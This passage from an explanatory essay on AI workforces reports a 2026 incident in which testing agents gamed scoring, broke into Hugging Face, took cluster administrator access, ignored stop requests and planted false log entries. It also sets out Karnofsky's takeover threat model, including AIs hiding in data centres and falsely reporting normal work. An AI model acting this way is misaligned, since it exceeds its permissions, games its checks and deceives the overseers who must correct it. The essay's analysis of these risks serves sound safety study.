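Suppose AI workers took over half of the human tasks in such a laboratory, mainly the reading, planning and analysis. With the same equipment, the laboratory would make discoveries at most 2.25 times as fast for each dollar spent. Even an AI workforce that was ten times larger or superintelligent couldn't exceed this limit without taking over more of the work. In Jones's model, infinitely good machines would have to do about half of all human research tasks to make research ten times faster, and machines that became only about ten times better would have to do 80%.

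The length of trials is a separate limit from their cost. If drugs need six years of human trials, AI could put ten times as many into trials, given enough patients and money, but the first would still take six years. Medicine could then see a century's worth of new drugs in a decade, with most arriving near the end of it.

How much weight these limits deserve depends on the exponent of −1. Jones's main evidence is an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, which found values below zero in all of them and a median of about −1. That study looked at differences between people in research teams, so applying it to machines requires a further assumption. Jones also points to his own field, economics, where a computer can do in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, but progress has not sped up by nearly as much.

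The exponent also explains most of the disagreement with MacAskill and Moorhouse. They and Jones use similar figures for labour's share of research spending, and both consider a tenfold speed-up. But MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula lets thinking replace equipment indefinitely, while in Jones's formula the equipment sets a ceiling. Even with that ceiling, AI that did all the human work, including lab work, could speed research up ninefold. The ceiling is much lower if AI workers can only think, because people would still have to run the experiments.

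They also disagree about how fast and slow fields combine. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat overall progress as an average, so great advances in mathematics and computing could outweigh a standstill in medicine. Jones expects the slow fields to count for more, because of the Baumol effect. He calls this a double bottleneck, with one inside each field of research and another across the economy. He also argues that AI could matter enormously without a tenfold speed-up. If productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards would be about 50 times higher after 150 years. That would change human life as much as the Industrial Revolution did, over a similar length of time.

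### How far AI research has changed by 2026

These limits are easiest to see in practice in the AI companies' own research, because most of the work happens on computers and the companies have more AI workers than anyone else. In 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports the same bottleneck, though its headline gives a higher share.

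Anthropic calls this an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the time the other parts take. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of the week writing code, 20% reviewing it, and 40% choosing experiments and waiting for their results. If AI writes all the code instantly, the same work takes 60% of the time, and research goes 1.67 times as fast. If the extra code also doubles the time spent on review, research goes only 1.25 times as fast. Whether AI writes 80% or 90% of the code makes little difference by comparison, so the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much research has sped up.

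Companies can automate review, as the firm He and colleagues studied largely did. Choosing what to investigate looks harder to automate, judging by METR's failure to get useful new tests from models. In Jones's terms, AI is taking over a growing share of the tasks, but those that remain include setting the goals the other tasks serve.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic considers three futures possible. Progress could stall, which the company thinks unlikely because it sees no sign of the trend flattening. AI could take over its own development completely. Or efficiency could keep rising while people still choose the direction, so that a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic believes it is on this last path, which is close to the human-level scenario.

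Gains that large would require AI to do nearly everything. With Jones's exponent of −1, researchers could achieve a hundred times as much on the same budget only if AI took over work that now accounts for at least 90% of spending. For a thousandfold gain, the share would have to be about 97%, leaving 3% for all human decisions, human review and equipment that AI can't improve.

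## Robots, factories and the growth of physical production

An AI worker can design a bridge, but it needs people or machines to pour the concrete. If only people can do physical work, that limits the economy's gain to roughly 50%, the figure Charles Jones calculated for unlimited cognitive labour. If AI systems can also control machines that do the physical work, those machines can build more machines, along with the chips and power plants that AI workers need.

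Investors could then double labour and machines together in physical industries too. How fast production grew would depend on how long an industrial economy takes to build a copy of itself, including its steel, electricity and buildings.

### Three stages of industrial growth

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect physical production to speed up in three stages.

| Stage | What does the physical work | Estimated growth | AI it needs |
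|---|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People following instructions from AI | Tenfold output within a few years | Human-level |
| Autonomous robot factories | Robots and other machines under AI control | A doubling about once a year | Human-level, including control of machines |
| Nanotechnology | Very small machines that can build almost any structure physics allows | Possibly a doubling every week or so | Far beyond human level, or a very long research effort |

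The first stage could begin before good robots exist. An AI system could watch a repair through a worker's camera and explain each step, so that a former accountant could do much of what a trained mechanic does. AI could also run factories better, but better management alone would fall far short of a tenfold gain. Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving reports in the third part of his technical series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) that an American plant in the top tenth of its industry gets at least 50% more output from the same inputs than an average one. He attributes about a third of such differences to things AI could supply, such as management and research, which implies a gain of around 17%. Most of a tenfold increase would have to come from new technology, new machinery and office workers moving into physical jobs.

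The estimate for the second stage assumes that cognitive work is fully automated and that physical technology is the same as today's. Binder reached a similar figure by a different method, using industrial statistics.

The case for the third stage rests partly on biology, which shows that very fast self-copying is possible. Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* covers the argument for weekly doublings. The fastest algae double every couple of hours, but they can't generate electricity or carry energy over long distances. Binder argues in the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* that nanotechnology that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would still take weeks to double, though he can't rule out doubling in several days if everything happened locally. Nobody knows how to build such machines. A large human-level workforce might eventually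 work it out, but we can't count on that in this scenario.

### Binder's calculation

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) asks how fast an economy could grow if robots and AI did all the work but every industry kept its current methods. He assumes no further inventions and no superintelligence.

His data come from the United States government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from all the others. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, includes electricity, ore and machining. The latest detailed tables cover 2017, and companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry holds. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the country would need in 1950, and the projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

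With only one industry, which made everything it needed, the calculation would be short:

g = (1 − a) / k − d

Here g is the growth rate, a is the share of output that production uses up as materials, k is the value of buildings and equipment needed for each dollar of yearly output, and d is the share of those buildings and equipment that wears out each year. Suppose each dollar of output uses up 50 cents of materials and needs 70 cents of buildings and equipment, a tenth of which wears out every year. If the industry reinvests everything, it grows at 0.5/0.7 − 0.1, or about 0.61 a year. With continuous compounding, the doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693) divided by 0.61, or about 1.1 years.

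These inputs are only for illustration, but the answer matches Binder's first result for the whole economy. He solves the same problem for 398 industries at once in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Steelmakers need machinery and machinery makers need steel, so no industry can outgrow its suppliers for long. If x is the list of every industry's output, the balance is

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

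A lists the materials each industry uses, D lists the replacements for what wears out, and K lists the buildings and equipment each industry needs. Only one mix of industries lets them all grow together at the fastest possible rate, and standard mathematics gives both the mix and the rate.

That first result treats labour as free, but Binder then adds the cost of robots and chips. He assumes a robot body costs $30,000 and works around the clock. At $30 an hour, it does about $260,000 of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. To estimate computing costs, he uses Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 operations a second for a human brain. On that basis, a server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, can replace more than a hundred workers. Epoch AI's central estimate for OpenAI implies about 120 workers on the same number of chips, though neither figure comes from running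 robots.

The table gives the doubling times implied by Binder's growth rates as he adds one complication after another.

| What the calculation includes | Plants keep today's hours | Plants run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 months | 10 months |
| Also the cost of robots and chips | 15 months | 11 months |
| Also costlier mining and energy | 16 months | 12 months |
| Also delays in building and delivery | 18 months | 14 months |
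| Also people consuming about half the output | 36 months | 26 months |

Even in the slowest of these cases, output grows about 26% a year, not far below the 30% that counts as explosive. However, Binder measures physical output, not GDP. If machines made everything, manufactured goods would become so cheap that their dollar value would be a poor measure of how much the economy produced.

Growth is much faster than national totals would suggest. With capital worth 3.5 times yearly output and 5% of it wearing out each year, an economy that reinvested everything would take about three years to double. But much of that capital is houses, shops and hospitals, which don't help to make more machines, and Binder's economy builds few such buildings. Construction's share of output rises from 4.7% to 19.5% and machinery's from 1.1% to 17.1%, while robots make up only 1.4%.

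### Getting there from today's economy

No country has an economy like that, so the first doubling would be slower. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder starts with a simple model in which investors put a fixed share of today's output into a new automated sector. The time until that sector is as large as the old economy is

T = ln(1 + gk/s) / g

where s is the share of output they invest and k is again capital per dollar of output. If they invest 13% of GDP, which is about what the United States now spends on physical capital, the economy doubles in about five years. If they invest only 0.1%, it still doubles in about twelve, because most of the new sector's growth comes from reinvesting its own output.

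His fuller model covers 71 industries and keeps consumption from falling below its present level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, since the country makes little of either compared with what fast growth requires. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest to double because they are already large and need a lot of capital. If the economy saves half its output and new capital takes six months to come into use, utilities double after 4.3 years and double again 2.3 years later.

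These models assume a planner who invests in exactly the right industries. Real companies would guess, copy one another and sometimes build the wrong things. Binder also starts from the point when AI can already do all the work, so the years that employers and regulators need to adjust would add to the timeline.

But companies wouldn't keep methods that suit human workers. In the third part of the series, Binder looks at what they could change without inventing anything. Automated factories need no offices, canteens or payroll departments. When output doubles every year, a cheap machine that lasts a few years is a better buy than an expensive one that lasts thirty. Old methods could also become worthwhile again, because a steel mill from 1947 needed more workers but less machinery per tonne. He estimates that such changes would cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. The least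 certain part is how much less durable builders could make each kind of equipment before it stopped working properly.

A reader of the series asked who would buy all these goods, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Binder calculates that bringing everyone in the world to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or between three and four doublings. Beyond that, growth at this pace would need some other purpose, such as an arms race.

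### Shulman on robots that build robots

The researcher Carl Shulman made a similar argument in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, but he reasoned from particular industries instead of national accounts. He argued that car makers already produce complicated machines out of metal, motors and electronics, and could switch to making robots much as they switched to making weapons in the Second World War. Robots that worked day and night would soon earn back their cost, and their owners could spend the money on more robots.

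Shulman expected software to improve first, because a better program can run immediately on every existing chip, while a better chip design helps only the chips made afterwards. New robot designs have the same limit as new chip designs, so even a very good one takes years to replace the existing machines.

A robot's payback time is a poor guide to how fast robots can multiply. In Binder's figures, a robot earns back its price in six weeks, but the economy takes about a year to double because new robots also need factories, machine tools and power. The six-week figure also assumes a wage of $30 an hour, which would not last once robots were plentiful. Robot production could start quickly using car factories, as Shulman describes, but these other needs would slow it down afterwards.

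### Raw materials and energy

Metals are a relatively small obstacle to growth. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost have little effect on the total. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder finds that mining each tonne of iron, the main metal in a fast-growing economy, would take at most 1.4 times as much equipment if the economy were ten times larger.

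Copper supply is harder to expand. Copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Doubling the economy would push miners to ore with about 0.37%, and a tenfold expansion would push them to around 0.15%. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper is bound up in ordinary rock, and extracting it might take a hundred to a thousand times as much energy. Manufacturers could use aluminium instead for most electrical purposes, since an aluminium cable is thicker than a copper one carrying the same current but weighs half as much. In Binder's model, making copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines ten times as capital-intensive lowers the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.77.

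Energy is the more serious limit. About 1,500 billion barrels of recoverable oil remain. Building a second economy the size of today's would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and expanding to five times today's size would take at least 2,500 billion. Coal could last far longer, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate. If the economy ran on nuclear power, with plants running around the clock, it would double in about 17 months, compared with 11 months on fossil fuels before they get scarcer.

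Binder's corresponding figure for solar power is 18 months, but it includes only four hours of battery storage. One reader objected that this is not nearly enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. In later work on energy, he considers a different solar power design, with thin plastic panels built to last one year and batteries made from iron. He calculates that this equipment and the factories that make it could double in ten days to a month. That is a lower limit on the doubling time for a single industry, and it depends on solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale. The 17 months for nuclear power is a better guide to what present technology could do.

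### Construction and permits

A half-built factory produces nothing. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years to build. Materials arrive throughout construction, so on average they sit unused for about half of that time.

Binder finds that these delays slow growth but do not prevent it. If buildings took four years to finish and equipment took six months, the doubling time would rise from 11 months to about 18. The delay matters more as growth gets faster, because the economy then loses a larger share of its potential output with each idle month.

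Binder's faster estimates assume that AI eliminates regulatory delays completely, but even clever engineers can't do that unless governments agree. If the economy doubled every year, officials would also need to approve about twice as many mines, power lines and factories each year as the year before. Binder replies that if one American state refuses to allow robot factories, a neighbouring state can take the business, and that countries would face the same competitive pressure. This is a good reason to doubt that a ban would hold everywhere, but a weaker reason to expect quick approval, since governments that want growth already take years to approve power plants.

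### Parts that are hard to replace

An input-output table combines millions of products into a few hundred industries. If a robot needs a special bearing that only two companies make, the table counts it as part of a much larger category, so a shortage of that bearing wouldn't show up. Leontief's success with steel doesn't show that the method can catch such shortages, since steel is a bulk material and he was projecting an economy that grew at an ordinary pace.

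Advanced chips are the most obvious example. In the discussion under Binder's first part, one reader argued that chip factories could hold back everything else because they are extremely complex and take years to build. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital the economy needs, so companies could allow for long delays by expanding chip production early. The reader answered that more money might not speed up the industry, and that the shortage could arrive after several doublings instead of at the start. Binder conceded that he had not studied the industry in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger category.

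Magnets are another example. Many of the strongest motors use permanent magnets that need the rare metal dysprosium to work at high temperatures. Dysprosium comes mainly from clays in southern China and Myanmar, where it is mixed with other rare metals in fixed proportions. Producing much more of it would mean mining 50 to 100 times its weight in unwanted material. Motors can use ordinary ferrite magnets instead, but these store only about a tenth as much energy.

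Engineers have solved many shortages like these, and a huge AI workforce would add many more engineers. But each redesign takes testing and new tooling, and an economy that doubled every year would keep running into new shortages. Binder's one-year figure is therefore best read as an estimate of how fast the main industries could grow if shortages of minor inputs didn't hold them up.

### What robots can do in 2026

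Binder's figures assume robots that can replace people, and no such robots are on sale. Full-size humanoid robots cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars in 2026, because companies make few of them and do a lot of custom engineering. The Chinese company Unitree charges about $13,500 for the G1, a humanoid the size of a child, and Binder cites reports that Tesla wants to lower the price of its adult-sized Optimus to $20,000.

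Price may not be the main problem. Binder also tested a case where robots cost ten times as much, or $300,000, and AI workers need ten times as much computing power. In that case, the economy still doubles in 2.1 years with factories running the same hours as today.

Robot production would have to grow enormously. Binder describes the present output of autonomous robots as near zero, and his model has more than 20 million at work after about four years. He compares this with a 2025 Epoch AI study of the supply of parts, which found that manufacturers could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand rose very sharply. The study also found that established kinds of robot had doubled in number every 10 to 16 months.

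The largest uncertainty is whether robots will be able to do the work. According to Binder, current systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, and language models can direct robot arms and fly drones. He argues that the hardware is already good enough. People have handled radioactive material by remote control since the late 1940s, and surgeons have operated through machines. Amputees have farmed and welded using a hook with two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. He thinks robots have lacked a mind to control them, and that an AI system able to do every remote job would have the skills to do so.

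These examples show that simple hands can do skilled work under human control, but not that AI can control them equally well or do so for a whole shift. Suppose a robot makes one movement every 30 seconds and gets 99% of them right. It will fail a little more than once an hour. If a person needs five minutes to fix each failure, they can look after ten robots. At 95% reliability they can look after only two, and at 99.9% a hundred. A demonstration in which a robot folds one shirt provides very little evidence of how reliable it is.

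Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short again. He expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then. On this reasoning, robots that are 99% reliable could already support a large expansion. Robots that are 95% reliable, however, would leave half the physical work of supervision and repair to people, and production would stop growing after little more than one doubling.

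## Who holds power over an AI workforce, and whether it could overpower people

If AI workers and robots did most of the work, their owners could run an economy, and perhaps an army, with little help from anyone else. Rulers and owners have never been in that position. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, and companies need people to make what they sell. Being needed gives people some power even where they cannot vote, because workers can strike, taxpayers can leave and soldiers can refuse to shoot.

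An AI workforce would weaken workers' power as it took over more jobs. Taxes on personal income and payrolls bring in more than four fifths of US federal revenue, so the government loses money when people lose work. If most income went to the owners of AI, the government would depend on them instead. This would take time, since even in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, American workers receive 45% of all income.

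### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that governments and companies with an AI workforce would lose their reason to invest in people. The argument has four steps:

1. Governments and companies invest in people partly because it pays. A government that builds good schools later collects more tax from better-paid workers.
2. AI that does the same work for less gives them the income without the workers.
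3. Schools, wages and unemployment benefits then cost money and bring little in return, so governments and companies spend less on them.
4. People without jobs can't threaten to stop working, so they have little to bargain with when the spending falls.

The name refers to the resource curse. Governments that rely on oil or mineral revenue have less need of productive taxpayers, and many do less to raise living standards than governments of countries with more varied economies. In *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?*, Drago and Laine (2025) doubt that a universal basic income would solve the problem, because people would be hoping for payments from a government that no longer needed anything from them.

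But oil does not ruin every country that has it, and Norway is the usual counterexample. *It's the rents, stupid! The political economy of the resource curse* traces the curse to patronage and the pursuit of political favours, and institutions that keep officials impartial can limit both. If so, a well-governed country might escape the intelligence curse too. A LessWrong commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* objects that Norway and the Congo, the usual comparison, differ in too many ways to prove that institutions made the difference. Norway also built its institutions before it found oil, when the state still needed its taxpayers. Existing institutions might not last once governments no longer need people's work.

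The treatment of pensioners is a better reason for hope. Most of them no longer work, but rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Votes can therefore protect people whose labour nobody needs, at least while other people are still working and paying taxes. No democracy has yet had to manage with hardly anyone working.

The same commenter finds it implausible that AI would stop improving just when it could do every job but was not yet dangerous. The human-level scenario assumes something close to this, so the objection doesn't refute the argument within the scenario. But a government might take decades to run down its schools and hospitals, and AI might not stay at human level that long.

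Drago and Laine want developers to build tools that make people more productive instead of replacing them, and to let ordinary people own and control AI themselves. They also want countries to strengthen democracy before AI can do most jobs. Wide ownership would replace some of the income and influence that people lose when AI takes their jobs. But property is secure only if a government protects it, so ownership would still depend on the political institutions that the curse threatens.

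### Seizure of power by a small group

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers people who deliberately use AI to take over a country, whereas the intelligence curse requires no plot. A coup today requires many helpers. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. An AI workforce could do the work of soldiers and officials who might refuse.

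Suppose a coup needs 1,000 soldiers and each is 99% likely to obey. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is about 1 in 23,000. But if the soldiers are robots running copies of one model, and every copy reacts to the order the same way, the chance is 99%. The real difference would be smaller, because human soldiers influence one another and a coup can survive a few refusals.

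Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier:

- A head of state or company could order AI systems to be loyal to them personally, and use them in place of people who might object.
- Someone could secretly build loyalty to themselves into a model that others trust. If that model helped to develop its successors, it could pass the loyalty on.
- A small group could have exclusive access to AI that is very good at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

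The main objection is that armies, police forces and rival companies would have AI too. A company with human-level AI would have no ability that the rest of society lacked, and people would still control most of the weapons. A sudden coup by a company is therefore hard to imagine in the human-level scenario, unless it had far more chips than anyone else. A head of state has an easier route, because governments already have the authority to decide who staffs their armies and ministries. If a rival country automated its forces, a president could justify replacing soldiers with obedient machines as national defence.

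Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, that outsiders inspect models for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the most capable systems. Training AI to refuse illegal orders makes it less dangerous in the hands of a would-be dictator, but it also means the AI will sometimes disobey the people in charge of it. Developers would have to make those refusals reliable without teaching models to resist human control more generally.

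### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose power without anybody trying to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that this could happen through a long series of sensible decisions:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people take part in them. Consumers decide what sells, officials carry out policies, and artists and parents pass on ideas.
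2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in these roles. Organisations that insist on using people fall behind.
3. As each system relies less on people, it responds less to what they need.
4. Changes in one system affect the others. For example, companies run by AI could spend their profits on lobbying, and a government that relied on their taxes would have little reason to resist.

Every AI system in this story might do exactly what its operator asked. In a small example of the second step, the software company in He and colleagues' study cut back human review when the reviews began to hold up the programmers. That decision seems to have been reasonable, but if thousands of companies made similar ones about hiring, lending and investment, people would gradually stop overseeing much of the economy.

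Critics can reply that people would still own the companies. If AI does what its owners want, shareholders could tell it to change course, and AI advisers could warn voters about what was happening. The process would also be slow enough for people to notice, which is an advantage over a coup, but people can notice a problem without solving it. They have known about climate change for decades, yet each country still gains from burning fuel while the others cut back.

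The reply is also much more reassuring for people with a lot of capital than for everyone else, because someone who owns a tenth of an automated company can influence it and its former workers cannot. If AI stays obedient, gradual disempowerment therefore seems more likely to happen to most people than to all of them.

### Karnofsky's argument that AI could defeat humanity

AI systems might also work together against everyone, including their owners. Discussions of this danger usually involve superintelligence, but Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that systems no smarter than people could win by number. He compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. His argument needs four premises:

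- The AI population is very large and growing.
- Its members share aims that conflict with ours.
- They can coordinate.
- They can get enough money, chips, machines or human allies to protect themselves from being switched off, and eventually to win.

The first premise is the easiest to accept if human-level AI exists. Karnofsky's several hundred million copies would outnumber the members of the American armed forces by over 100 to 1. Estimates for present hardware are lower, but they are growing quickly. However, only the systems that would take part in an attack matter, and their number depends on the other premises.

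Karnofsky assumes the second premise for the sake of argument. He asks readers to suppose that AI systems coordinate to overthrow humanity "for some weird reason", and then considers whether they could succeed. His conclusion is therefore about what AI could do if it had such aims, not how likely it is to have them. Models trained in similar ways might well end up with similar aims, including unwanted ones. But an aim that leads a model to cheat on a test is very different from one that leads it to fight humanity, and an aim of fighting humanity would have to persist across many unrelated jobs.

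### What 1,200 agents did in July 2026

The evidence about coordination is now much better. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, examines about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI published its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

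On 8 July, an agent that could not solve its task left a request for help where other agents could find it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They broke into its systems and obtained some private data.

The agents were trying to get a good score. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks they discussed came from a set that none of its models had ever solved. The agents had already found a way to produce correct answers by cheating, but they assumed that the scoring program would check how they had produced them. METR used AI to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and 97 showed interest in learning about the scoring program or gaining access to it. OpenAI's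 version of the program did not check how answers were produced, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

The agents organised themselves quickly. One of them sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 agents METR sampled had received work traceable to it. Agents divided up projects and made rules for when others should pause. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information. When one agent accidentally impersonated another, several began signing their messages cryptographically. METR concluded that the group reached milestones a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with far more time.

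The agents also got in one another's way. Some overwrote shared work or ignored requests to stop, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan before going ahead. METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The agents never found a general way to fool the scoring program during the period METR studied.

The agents' ethical limits were uneven. Some refused to take part because the attack was clearly wrong. Others rejected a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset because they considered the email manipulative, although their group was breaking into computers. None of the agents in METR's records tried to alert a human, and METR found only three to six that considered it.

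The incident makes Karnofsky's third premise much easier to believe. The agents needed only a way to leave messages in order to coordinate, without a prior plan or intelligence beyond human level. However, OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams on some tasks, and it thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of that training, so coordination may be partly a skill that developers teach.

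It provides weaker evidence for the second premise. The agents were pursuing a test score, and METR did not report that they planned to control or harm people. But 66 of the 100 agents showed a broader interest in gaining access to shared infrastructure or login details, so a narrow aim had led them to seek access that could serve many other purposes. METR did not investigate whether they would have done anything worse in other circumstances.

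The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. It ran with fewer safeguards than public models. In a later test, OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it used the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT. But this result comes from the company's own test, and even at the lower rate, a large enough workforce could still include many agents that misbehave.

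### Electricity, chips and robots

The most obvious objection to Karnofsky's fourth premise is that even a well-coordinated AI workforce needs computers, and people run the power stations and chip factories that those computers depend on. People could switch off the data centres or stop sending new chips. If a third of the chips wore out each year, as a three-year lifetime implies, and none were replaced, the AI population would shrink by half in about 20 months.

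Karnofsky expects hostile AI systems to prepare before they do anything obvious. They could earn money online and pay people to rent servers for them, perhaps without those people knowing they worked for an AI. They could also stay inside a company's data centre and falsely report to the company that they were doing their normal work. Once they had a secure base, they could buy more computers, recruit more people, and try to take control of robots or weapons.

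A large AI workforce would be difficult to hide because it would need so much electricity. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts for each. Epoch AI's central estimate is 15 AI workers per H100-equivalent, so by a rough calculation a million workers would need about 75 megawatts, roughly the average consumption of 60,000 American homes. (Epoch AI's 90% interval implies a range of about 2 megawatts to 1.3 gigawatts.) A secret data centre of 75 megawatts would attract attention. Ten thousand workers would need less than one megawatt and would be far easier to disguise as an ordinary business, but that many workers of human ability could not overpower people by themselves.

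AIs that hide inside existing data centres avoid this problem, because people supply the electricity and chips without knowing how they are being used. The July incident gives some reason to worry about this, since by 19 July the agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI has not reported that they set up a lasting base there.

Taking over the physical economy would be much harder. Until robots can maintain power stations and make chips, an AI workforce that killed or drove away the people who do this work would also destroy itself. It might threaten or pay them instead, as human rulers have done with populations far larger than their armies. Dependence on human workers therefore protects humanity better from extinction than from losing control. This protection would weaken with each factory that robots could run without people.

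### Rival models and early detection

If a dozen companies had their own AI models, an attack by one model might fail because the others defended people. Karnofsky also considers this possibility, and argues that it would not help if the models all had aims that conflicted with ours and were willing to cooperate. The outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of the AI systems compared with those of humans.

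That reply holds only if models are likely to cooperate. In the attack on Hugging Face, about 95% of the agents were copies of a single OpenAI model, and about 5% were copies of another, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models worked together, but they came from one company and had the same kind of task. Nobody yet knows whether models from rival companies would cooperate as readily, especially if their tasks put them in competition. A war between them would not necessarily benefit people, though it might give people time to react.

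Early detection would help more, if people acted on it. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he compares an AI takeover to a revolution, in which people can go from obeying to fighting very quickly once they see that others will join them. The comparison is imperfect because a revolution divides a country, while nearly everyone would have a reason to oppose an AI takeover.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before its agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face. In late May 2026, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team rebuilt the affected system, which happened to wipe the messages, but the people leading the response did not realise what the messages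 meant. Agents had rebuilt the board by 8 July. OpenAI identified its agents' role in the attack only on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had cut off their access.

The failure was avoidable. OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning, but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the software's current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It now requires such monitoring for its more capable models. When one of the most serious alerts arrives, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

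This may work well while models write down what they intend to do. METR found that the agents rarely tried to deceive people, because they were trying to fool the scoring program instead. But about 7% of the records contained false entries the agents created while testing ways to disguise their actions. These entries were easy to spot, but METR can't rule out that it missed subtler ones. Agents that wanted to hide from people would presumably be more careful.

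### One flaw in a million copies

A million people working for one organisation have different weaknesses. One may take bribes, another may panic in an emergency, and a third may believe a clever fraudster, but managers can usually rely on most of the others to behave properly. A million copies of the same model may all have the same weakness, and a single situation or message may trigger it in every copy.

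Suppose each worker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing something dangerous on any given day. The table compares a million people who fail independently with a million AI copies that always fail together.

| | Independent people | Copies that fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per day | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A typical day | About 1,000 failures | No failures |
| The worst day in about three years | About 1,100 failures | Probably a million failures |

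The average is the same in both cases, but an organisation can plan for about 1,000 failures a day much more easily than for none on most days and a million on a single day. Short tests would also make the copies look safer than the people, because nothing would go wrong until a situation arose that triggered the failure.

A shared flaw weakens supervision too. If a worker and an inspector each miss 1 in 100 dangerous mistakes independently, only 1 in 10,000 gets past both. If the inspector is a copy that misses exactly the same mistakes, 1 in 100 still gets through. METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the enormous volume of records from July, even though copies of it had joined the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and could not rule out that some of the model's analysis was deliberately misleading.

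Real copies do not always behave alike. They receive different tasks and read different messages, and some agents refused to join an attack that other copies were leading. But copies can also influence one another. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent had paused because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued. Messages like this can lead copies to fail in the same way even when their different circumstances would otherwise have made them act differently.

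Copying has an important safety advantage, because developers can study a flaw in a few copies and then correct it in all of them. An employer can't remove a prejudice from a million employees that quickly. But developers have to find the flaw in time and be able to take the model out of use while they fix it. OpenAI could deactivate the main model in the July incident because it was a research prototype that no customers relied on. If a flawed model did a third of a country's office work, switching it off would halt that work at once, and every company that used it would have a reason to argue for keeping it on.

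## How these scenarios differ from superintelligence scenarios

Most superintelligence scenarios also include an enormous workforce of human-level AI, but it lasts only a few months because its main job is to invent better AI. The two kinds of scenario therefore differ mainly in how long AI stays near human level once companies can run it in large numbers.

### Aschenbrenner's decade of progress in a year

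Leopold Aschenbrenner described a superintelligence scenario in "From AGI to Superintelligence", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected that by about 2027 a leading laboratory could run AI systems equivalent to 100 million human researchers, all working on better algorithms for AI. In 2024, such a laboratory employed a few hundred researchers.

Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms alone were multiplying effective compute about threefold a year, or 100,000-fold in a decade. If automated AI researchers made algorithms improve ten times faster, a decade of progress would take one year. He compared this gain to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but starting from systems already as good as expert researchers.

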